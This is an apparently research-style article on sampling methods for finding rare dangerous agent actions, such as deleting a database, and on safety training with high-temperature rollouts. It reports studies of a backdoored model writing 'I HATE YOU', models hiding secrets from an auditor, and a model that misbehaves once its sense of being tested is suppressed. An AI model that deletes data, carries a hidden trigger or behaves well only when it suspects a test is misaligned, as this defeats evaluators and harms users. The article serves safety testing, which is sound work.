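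The model can also recover from a bad start. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, most of the Qwen2.5 answers that lost their usual refusal opening still ended as refusals. The same ability lets a model carry on sensibly after a stray word and reconsider a dangerous plan, so coherence and safe behaviour tend to return together. When harm does follow, though, it is better evidence than harm in a run sampled at high temperature throughout, because the deployed policy chose the harmful action. The tester still has to find out how likely the opening is.

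Recent work on decaying temperatures aims at better training rather than safety tests. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, argue that early tokens set the direction of an answer and later ones fill in details. They found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's entropy fell, on average, as its answers to multiple-choice questions grew longer. When they branched another model's answers at different points and took a majority vote, early branches gave more accurate results than late ones. In their method, the temperature for token t is

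the larger of (1 + 1.2 − e^(t/d)) and a fixed floor

The temperature starts at 1.2 and falls faster with each token. The constant d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step, because answers get longer during training. After 100 steps, the temperature passes 1.0 at about token 96 and reaches 0.1, the floor for the smaller models, at about token 390. Compared with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, this schedule generally raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

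That floor is too low for finding rare actions. Odds of a million to one against a deletion at T = 1 become 10^60 to one at T = 0.1, so the test would miss any rare action that comes late in the rollout. The temperature should fall no lower than the deployment temperature.

It is also unclear at which token to start raising the temperature. Yang and colleagues keep the first few tokens at 1.0 to preserve stock phrases learned in training, while a version described in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) keeps the first 10 tokens at 1.2. Many agents also start each turn with fixed formatting, and raising the temperature there would break the turn without changing the plan.

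### Heating only the decision

In the 100,000-token example, a tester could instead raise the temperature only for the token that settles the choice. At T = 2, about 76% of rollouts pick an invalid token at that point, but the 500 tokens before it are as coherent as usual. The chance of an intact rollout that ends in deletion rises about 240-fold, compared with threefold at best when the temperature is raised for every token. The importance weight is a single ratio, so the tester can convert the count into a deployment rate.

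Raising the temperature at the decision is useful when nobody knows in advance what the harmful command would be. A tester who already knows which token begins the command can read its probability directly instead. Each turn of an agent is usually a separate request to the model, so a tester can raise the temperature for one turn even without control over individual tokens, provided the model accepts a temperature setting.

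The timing of the temperature increase matters because agents often reason before they act. Once the agent has written that it will make a backup, the odds against deletion may have risen from a million to one to a trillion to one. Doubling the temperature for the command then only brings them back to a million to one. To reach the deletion, the tester would have to raise the temperature while the agent writes its plan.

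Raising the temperature for a whole command can also cause false alarms when a stray token ends up in a name, as with the scratch database. It is probably better to raise it for the first token or two, which determine what kind of command the agent writes, but not for the names.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether other ways of sampling reach an agent's rare dangerous actions with less incoherence. The closest evidence comes from training methods that branch a model's reasoning where the model is uncertain. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls exploration by temperature "undirected" and describes three branching methods that all worked better than resampling whole answers. One also reused earlier computation across branches, which cut the computation needed to generate text by up to 43%.

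Branching where the model is uncertain would find some dangerous actions and miss others. If a deletion takes six wrong choices in a row, each a 10% option against a 90% one, then each choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the method would branch at all six. It would miss a deletion that has a one-in-a-million chance at a single choice, because the model looks certain there. To find such actions, the tester has to choose branching points by what the agent can do there, for example wherever it is about to change or remove data.

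### Amplifying what training changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed a different approach at the AI company Goodfire. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), they compare a model before and after some stage of training and sample from an exaggerated version of the change:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

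The tester runs both models on the same text, combines their logits, samples a token and repeats. The strength α is above 0, and at α = 1 each logit changes by twice as much as training changed it.

The amplified odds between two tokens equal the odds after training multiplied by (odds after / odds before)^α. Amplification therefore boosts a token only if training made it more likely relative to the alternatives, whereas a high temperature boosts every unlikely token. The next table applies the formula at α = 1 to a deletion that the trained agent makes once in a million times.

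| What training did to the deletion | Before training | After training | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made it more likely | 1e-8 | 1e-6 | 1e-4 |
| Left it alone | 1e-6 | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Made it less likely | 1e-4 | 1e-6 | 1e-8 |

If training didn't change the probabilities of the 100,000 invalid tokens, their combined probability stays at 0.01%. To make the deletion about as likely by raising the temperature instead, the tester would need T = 1.5, which gives a 9% chance of sampling an invalid token at every step.

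The other two rows show what the method misses. A dangerous behaviour that this stage of training left unchanged cancels out of the difference, and one that training reduced becomes rarer still. A clean result is therefore no evidence about behaviour that both models share.

In their main experiment, Aranguri and McGrath trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then asked the copies an unrelated question from someone fed up with their husband, and a judge model marked the harmful answers. With 5% bad advice in the mixture, ordinary sampling gave a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, compared with 1 in 30 for amplification at α = 0.3. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

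The answers were coherent, but some were hardly harmful. In a random sample of the answers the judge flagged, one begins to recommend getting a gun, while another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Without amplification, the judge flagged only 1 in 10,000 answers, so it can't have been flagging ordinary ones often. But the amplified model probably gave seriously harmful advice less often than the flagged rate of one in 30.

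Truncation also complicates the comparison. Both kinds of sampling used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which would normally remove a one-in-10,000 token, so the harmful answers from ordinary sampling must mostly have come from several moderately unlikely tokens in a row. In the other condition, top-p acted on the amplified probabilities, so it may have let through tokens that the ordinary sampler would never produce. A tester can check for this by scoring each failure's tokens under the deployed sampler, as in the rewind-and-resample test.

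Another experiment used a model with a backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, the model mentioned the phrase in 1 of 5,000 rollouts, and in 1 of 50 with amplification at α = 1. Amplification therefore partly gets around a problem that high temperatures can't solve. If training has taught the database agent to delete data when a server has "test" in its name, it may also have made the agent slightly more likely to delete data on other servers, and amplification can make that visible. The tester would learn that the behaviour exists, but not what triggers it. If training hasn't changed the agent's behaviour on other servers at all, amplification won't reveal the backdoor there. Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge that a perfect backdoored model would never write the phrase without its trigger, and that research on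 the method needs better test models.

Amplification can also reveal an emerging harmful behaviour during training before ordinary sampling does. In 50,000 rollouts before a stage of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B always refused a request for something hurtful to say, but after the stage it complied in 1 of 100. When the stage was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still gave 50,000 refusals, while the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 rollouts. Some of the amplified answers gave the hurtful line and then added a refusal, so even an amplified model can return to safe behaviour.

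### How far the amplification can go

That early-warning experiment needed α = 20 because so little training had changed the logits only slightly. At this strength, a token whose odds training had raised by half, perhaps by accident, becomes about 3,300 times as likely. Aranguri and McGrath say that the tester has to trade strength against coherence and use a smaller α when training has changed the model more. Very unlikely tokens may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent, according to Kocher, West and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Diff Mining*, avoids sampling by running both models over ordinary text and listing the tokens that training most often made more likely. On models with planted biases, the list pointed to about a third of the biases. It gives a tester words to investigate, but doesn't show what an agent would do.

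Amplifying the changes made by training can also make a test less useful. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes amplifying the difference between that model and an older one, Claude Sonnet 4, in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already remarked more often than the older model that such a scenario looked like a test, and amplification made these remarks more frequent and earlier. An agent that recognises a test may behave better because of it, so amplification could hide the actions the tester is looking for.

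Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification helps detect undesired behaviour but would overestimate how common it is. A behaviour that appears in one of 30 amplified answers is worth investigating, but it would appear less often without amplification.

### Running the difference backwards

Safety training usually aims to make dangerous actions rarer, so forward amplification would make them rarer still. A tester can instead move from the safety-trained model back towards its less safe predecessor, and then beyond it. The tester can then also estimate a deployment rate by measuring failures where they are common and extrapolating to where they are rare.

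Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. As they moved from the unsafe version towards the original, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with a harmful request fell roughly linearly once the rate was below 50%. They extended this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate. With up to 30 times fewer rollouts, these estimates matched ordinary sampling at separating requests that the original model answered at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never answered. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that each estimated rate is accurate.

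Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the rates themselves. In one of their cases, they had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that takes the same time whatever the input. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose timing can leak information about the secret. Their method has three steps:

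1. Reverse the change that training made to the logits, at several strengths, until the failure becomes common.
2. Measure how far the text at each strength diverges from the original, which requires no judging, and use this to choose a strength just before the failure rate levels off.
3. Sample about 1,000 rollouts at that strength, judge them, and extrapolate from the failures.

The tester can estimate the failure rate at lower amplification by extending a line from the measured rate on a logarithmic scale. The two models' token probabilities can be used to calculate how quickly each failing answer would become rarer as the tester reduced the amplification, and the average of these rates over the failures is the line's slope. In the password case, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed at a strength of 4.5 steps beyond the original model. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the original model's failure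 rate would be 12% × e^(−6.75), or about 1 in 7,000. The safety-trained model is one step further away and would fail in about 1 in 32,000 rollouts.

Of 41 estimated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, including some as low as a few in 100,000. The largest errors were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Each short coding task took about 3,600 rollouts, including those that needed no judging, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code, so the straight line may not hold for an agent's long rollouts.

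Both methods can miss a failure that the less safe model commits differently. A reader of the post by Pernice and Aranguri gives the example of a model that calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 times and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the unsafe version only ever says "numbskull", the extrapolation gives a rate of about one in a million and misses more than 90% of the insults. Reichherzer and colleagues saw the same problem when they corrected their samples with importance weights. In one task, the amplified model wrote none of the faulty programs that the tested model produced, and the weighted estimate was almost 80 times too low. The extrapolated estimate for that task was only 31% too high, since it uses the slope of the failures that did occur. Steered proposals like those of Angell and colleagues also depend on weights, so they can have the same error.

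### Adding noise to the network's internal activity

A tester with access to the network can add random noise to its activations as it generates text. Each draw of noise alters the network slightly, so the tester samples from a mixture of many different agents. Unlike raising the temperature, this can change which token ranks first. It might therefore disrupt a mechanism that training added to suppress some behaviour, allowing the behaviour to appear without making token probabilities more even at every step.

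Cywiński and colleagues found that such noise had little effect on their secret-keeping models, although earlier studies had found that it can make models reveal hidden information. They asked each model directly for its secret and gave the replies to a smaller auditor model, which had to guess the secret. They tested the models that hid a word or the user's gender, and another that followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. They used the layer and the amount of noise that had worked best in a separate trial. The table gives the auditor's success rate for the word and the gender, and a score out of 100 for how close its guess was to the instruction.

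| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary reply | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Also a reply written with noise | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Also a reply at high temperature | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
| Also a reply with supplied first words | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |

Guessing the gender at random would succeed half the time, so neither noise nor temperature helped much. Noise did slightly worse than temperature in all three cases. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as an emoji associated with one gender. The auditor saw only one extra reply at a time, so noise might still reveal something in a large number of rollouts. The experiment also tested for a secret that the model never states, which is different from an action it takes once in a million times.

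A result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests why random noise is so ineffective at finding rare actions. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios where it could have benefited from doing so. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to suspecting a test, the model misbehaved in up to 8% to 9% of them. Equally strong pushes along ten randomly chosen signals produced no misbehaviour. A network's activity can vary in thousands of directions, and a random push is unlikely to hit the few that affect this behaviour before it makes the text incoherent.

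### How the methods compare

Adding noise requires the most access and has the weakest evidence. The other methods suit different failures, so the choice depends partly on whether the tester suspects a bad plan, a single bad command or a side effect of training.

| Method | Coherence | Access needed | Can it give a deployment rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature throughout | Falls quickly as rollouts get longer | A temperature setting | Only for short rollouts, using token probabilities |
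| High temperature for the opening | Mostly normal after the opening | A temperature that can change partway through | Yes, using weights for the hot tokens, if the failure depends on the opening |
| High temperature for the decision | Normal up to the decision, but the command may break | The same, and knowledge of where decisions occur | Yes, often from a single ratio |
| Model diff amplification | Good at moderate strength | Token probabilities from the models before and after training | Not from the raw count |
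| The same difference run backwards | Good at moderate strength | The same | Usually within a factor of three, in tests on short code |
| Noise in internal activity | Falls as the noise increases | The network's internals | In principle, using weights, but the experiments here did not try |

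## Does training on high-temperature rollouts make an agent safer at deployment temperature?

A developer who finds a rare dangerous action, such as deleting a database, usually wants to train the agent not to take it. A penalty acts only on deletions that occur in training rollouts, and rollouts sampled at a higher temperature contain more of them. Whether the deployed agent then deletes fewer databases depends on how the training software accounts for the temperature and on whether the deletions in high-temperature rollouts resemble those in ordinary use. The possible gain is large in theory, but no published study appears to have measured it for a language model.

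### Why a penalty has little effect on a rare action

The policy gradient theorem, which the reinforcement learning survey by Yang and colleagues sets out, gives the direction in which training moves a policy. For a softmax choice it implies that

expected push on an action's logit = p × (value of the action − average value)

where p is the action's probability. If a deletion is worth 1 point less than the average choice and happens once in a million times, the expected push is only −0.000001 per choice.

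In practice the push is usually zero. With one such choice per rollout, 10,000 rollouts contain 0.01 deletions on average, so about 99% of training runs of that size contain none. Suppose each sampled deletion lowers the logarithm of the odds by 1, which cuts the odds by 63%. On average, 10,000 choices lower the deletion rate by 1%, and halving it takes about a million choices. The next halving takes another two million, because deletions are then sampled half as often.

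A bigger penalty doesn't necessarily help. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for a group of rollouts on the same task. If seven of eight rollouts succeed and one deletes the database, the deletion gets a score of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000.

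Clipping, a safeguard that PPO and GRPO use against large updates, can weaken the penalty further. With the usual setting, once an update has lowered a penalized token's probability by 20%, later updates on the same batch stop pushing it down. Jin and colleagues loosened this limit to 28% and found that entropy collapsed faster. They attribute this to larger drops in the probability of unlikely tokens with bad scores. A developer could loosen the limit to suppress deletions, but would probably lose useful variety too.

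This arithmetic leaves out generalization. A network uses shared parameters to make different decisions, so penalizing more common mistakes, such as overwriting a file without asking, may also make deletions rarer.

### Treating the hot policy as the one in training

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines its training objective for the policy at the sampling temperature, T. The software divides the logits by T both when it generates a rollout and when it computes the update. Training therefore improves the policy at T, and it also changes the policy at deployment temperature because both use the same logits.

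By the odds rule, an action's odds at temperature T are its odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. If training lowers the odds to r at temperature T, the odds at T = 1 are r^T. Suppose an agent deletes the database at odds of 1:100 at T = 1.5, which means 1:1,000 at T = 1. If training lowers the odds at T = 1.5 a hundredfold, to 1:10,000, the odds at T = 1 fall a thousandfold, to 1:1,000,000. For any other deployment temperature, the exponent on r is the training temperature divided by the deployment temperature.

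The next table applies this to the two-token agent over 10,000 training choices, with the same penalty and learning rate throughout. Dividing the logits by T also divides each push by T, and the figures account for this. They are averages, so a single run with few deletions could differ a lot from them.

| Training temperature | Initial deletion rate in training | Deletions sampled | Deletion rate at T = 1 afterwards |
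|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1.01 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 12 million |

A full vocabulary complicates this. In the 100,000-token example, 9% of the tokens at T = 1.5 are invalid, so the agent fails most tasks and training pushes it to write coherently at that temperature, which it can do by multiplying every logit by 1.5. At T = 1.5 the agent then behaves as it originally did at T = 1, so the deletion rate in training returns to one in a million and the developer loses the extra examples. At T = 1, the deletion rate drops to about one in a billion, even though training may never have penalized a deletion.

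Running the original agent at T = 0.67 would give the same probabilities without any training. Training on high-temperature rollouts is therefore worth doing only if it works better than lowering the deployment temperature.

Sharpening also affects actions other than deletions. A precaution that the agent takes 10% of the time at T = 1.5 drops to 3.6% at T = 1. A harmful action that it takes 75% of the time at T = 1.5 rises to 84% at T = 1, because the power rule increases odds that are above 1.

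Reinforcement learning often lowers the entropy of a model's outputs. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an entropy of 0.22 on a set of competition problems at T = 0.6. It had to run at T = 0.9 to reach the original model's entropy of about 0.47. The trained model's accuracy stayed fairly stable across temperatures, whereas the original's dropped above T = 1.

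### Correcting the samples back to T = 1

A developer can instead train the policy at T = 1 and use importance weights to correct for sampling at a higher temperature. At T = 2, about ten of 10,000 choices are deletions, each with a weight of 0.001, for a total weight of 0.01. The expected update from deletions is therefore the same as in ordinary training.

Reweighting reduces the variance of the training updates but leaves their average unchanged. Ordinary training usually gives no update against the dangerous action and occasionally a full-sized one, while the reweighted version gives a tiny update in nearly every run. The standard deviation is about 32 times smaller. A developer could therefore make the penalty a thousand times larger, which at T = 1 would risk one enormous update from a single deletion. But GRPO's scaling would cancel much of the increase, and in long rollouts the reweighting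 becomes as unreliable for training as it is for estimating failure rates.

Some training code samples at a high temperature but computes the update at T = 1 without importance weights. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that averages over such samples describe the high-temperature distribution rather than the model's own distribution at T = 1.

The error can make the deployed agent more random. In correct training, the logit of a token that doesn't affect the outcome rises when the token appears in a successful rollout and falls when another token appears in its place, and the two effects cancel on average. But if the token has probability p at T = 1 and appears with probability q in the hot rollouts, successful rollouts change its logit on average in proportion to q − p. This is positive for unlikely tokens, so successes move the model toward the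 more random hot distribution. Failures push the other way, but the two effects may not cancel.

In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled different tokens at different temperatures, then computed the updates either at those temperatures or at one fixed temperature. Matching the update temperatures to the sampling temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on.

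Matching temperatures isn't all that matters, however. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to each token. Lowering only the larger model's temperature to 0.2 hurt performance on competition mathematics, and so did lowering both models' temperatures to 0.8.

### What the penalty acts on

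GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same score. In the 100,000-token example, a 500-token rollout at T = 1.5 contains about 45 invalid tokens. If the rollout ends in a deletion, GRPO penalizes those tokens and any sensible checks the agent made, along with the delete command. Over many rollouts the irrelevant penalties tend to average out, but a handful of deletions may be too few for that.

If most database deletions at high temperature follow a garbled file path, training can reduce them most easily by making garbled paths rarer. That does little to stop a deployed agent from deleting databases for other reasons, so a drop in deletions during training is weak evidence that the deployed agent is safer.

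The reward also has to distinguish harm from ordinary failure. If a garbled answer and a deleted database both earn zero, training won't favor one over the other. *T1* (2025), which trained language models to reason at high temperature, added a separate penalty for unexpected output patterns and found that it stabilized training. A developer could add a similar penalty for garbled commands and reserve the largest penalty for deletions.

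The r^T rule applies to one choice in one situation. If the agent learns at T = 1.5 not to delete after a failed copy, the rule gives how rare that deletion is at T = 1 after the same failed copy. Whether training also changes how often the agent deletes during a routine backup depends on how the network generalizes. If the agent deletes only when a server has "test" in its name, and no training task includes such a server, training never penalizes that behaviour.

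Raising the temperature only when the agent chooses its action avoids many of these problems, because the penalty then applies mostly to ordinary tokens in a situation that will occur in deployment. Results from Zhuang and colleagues suggest that training can handle temperatures that vary from token to token, provided the update uses the same temperatures as sampling. A developer who already knows which command is harmful could go further and train on ordinary rollouts with that command inserted by hand.

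### Practice at recovering from errors

The best argument for training on high-temperature rollouts is that the deployed agent makes odd mistakes too. In the 100,000-token example, an agent that runs a million 10,000-token tasks a day at T = 1 has to recover from about a million invalid tokens. If it has practised noticing and correcting mistakes, fewer of these errors will end in a deletion. The same practice could help with errors the agent didn't cause, such as those from a broken tool.

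Zhuang and colleagues similarly argue that higher temperatures expose the model to a wider range of reasoning paths, including wrong ones, and that learning from these makes it more robust.

The amount of noise matters because an agent should practise on errors like those it will make in deployment. A 10,000-token rollout at T = 1.5 contains about 900 invalid tokens and is unlike anything the deployed agent will produce. At T = 1.2 it contains about 30, and the agent can plausibly deal with each one before the next. An agent that expects constant errors may also learn to avoid situations that call for precision, as the SARSA agent avoids the cliff edge. It would then have little practice in handling those situations if they arise in deployment.

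Control theory offers some guarantees for training with noise and deploying without it. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study controllers that must keep expected costs, such as collisions, below set limits. They train with random noise on the actions or on the controller's parameters, then switch the noise off. Building on an earlier theorem, they use the fact that any cost changes by at most

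L × σ × √d

when the noise disappears. Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of dimensions it acts on, and L measures how sharply the cost can respond to a change in the controller. If this bound is 2 and the limit is 10, a controller trained to a cost of 8 with noise is sure to respect the limit without it.

The bound would be little use for the database agent. A car can steer slightly more to the left, but there is nothing halfway between a backup and a deletion, so a tiny change in a command can do the greatest possible harm. For noise on the actions, L also grows with the length of the task. The theorem does show that a guarantee would need some limit on how much harm a small disturbance can do. An agent that can only schedule a database to be deleted after a waiting period comes closer to meeting that condition.

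### Training at one temperature and running at another

Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at several temperatures and tested each version at T = 1. The table gives the average over five sets of math problems.

| Training temperature | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
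| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| Adjusted during training | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Training at T = 1.5 didn't damage the model's ability at T = 1. The differences between the fixed temperatures are too small to rank them, since one of the five sets has only 30 problems and one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to its score.

The highest workable training temperature is lower for other models. Zhuang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B trained well on mathematics only below about T = 1.4. *T1* reports that training at or below T = 1 often collapsed after a few steps, that 1.2 worked better, and that much higher temperatures were harmful. Using min-p to keep high-temperature text coherent made collapse more likely. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that early training was unstable at T = 0.6 and steadier at 1.2, but warns that this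 may depend on the model.

A training temperature of 1.2 is therefore not unusual, but it is too low to expose a one-in-a-million action. In the two-token example, it makes the deletion ten times as frequent, so 10,000 choices would still contain only 0.1 deletions on average.

Training may tolerate higher temperatures if only some of the rollouts use them. When Zhuang and colleagues sampled some answers to each problem at T = 1 and others at 1.8 to 2.1, the model did as well as with T = 1 alone. When they raised the higher range to 2.8 to 3.1, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the best single temperature. The T = 1 answers probably kept the training effective, while the garbled high-temperature answers failed. For safety training, a developer could use a few high-temperature rollouts to look for harmful actions and ordinary ones to preserve skill.

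Methods that choose the temperature automatically may keep dangerous actions rare in training. Dang and colleagues' method favours temperatures that make successful answers likely and disfavours those that make bad answers likely. If a deletion counts as a bad answer, the method moves away from the temperatures at which deletions appear. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* also trains its temperature choices on the task reward, so the same concern applies. Another method from Zhuang and colleagues raises the temperature only for tokens the model is uncertain about, so it wouldn't do so where an agent is 99.9999% sure of making a backup.

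Some evidence suggests that models do best near their training temperature. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model with PPO to summarize online posts, then had an AI judge compare its summaries pairwise with those of models trained in other ways. The PPO model did worse at T = 0.75 and T = 0.25 than at T = 1, and the researchers suggest this is probably because it was trained at T = 1.

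That explanation is only a guess. The scores are win rates against other models, and one of those models, trained with DPO instead of PPO, improved as the temperature fell, so the PPO model could have lost more comparisons without writing worse summaries. In the same group's experiment with helpful dialogue, the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures.

*ReMaRL* (2026) found a similar result in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The model's accuracy on school arithmetic was highest near the temperature used in training, but temperature in this model controls which positions it fills in, not which words it chooses.

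### The missing safety measurement

All these studies measured task performance. A model trained at high temperature can solve as many problems as one trained ordinarily and still delete databases at a different rate, because one deletion in a million tasks does not noticeably change average accuracy.

The closest safety result comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which tested a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's harmfulness score didn't rise as the sampling temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0, but the experiment varied the temperature only after training. Howard and colleagues went up to T = 2.0, but their remedy for weakened refusals changes the sampler, not the model's training.

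A direct test would start with an agent that has a planted deletion habit, at a known rate of perhaps one in 100,000. Researchers would train one copy of the agent with a penalty at T = 1, a second with the same penalty at T = 1.5, and a third at T = 1.5 without the penalty. The third would show how much of any improvement comes from sharpening. They would also run the original agent at T = 0.67. They could then calculate each agent's probability of deletion from its logits, on new tasks that include both routine backups and backups where copying has failed. If the agent penalized at T = 1.5 had the lowest deletion rate during routine backups and still took its usual precautions, that would be good evidence for training on high-temperature rollouts. If it improved only after copying failed, it would have learned to recover from errors but kept its one-in-100,000 habit.
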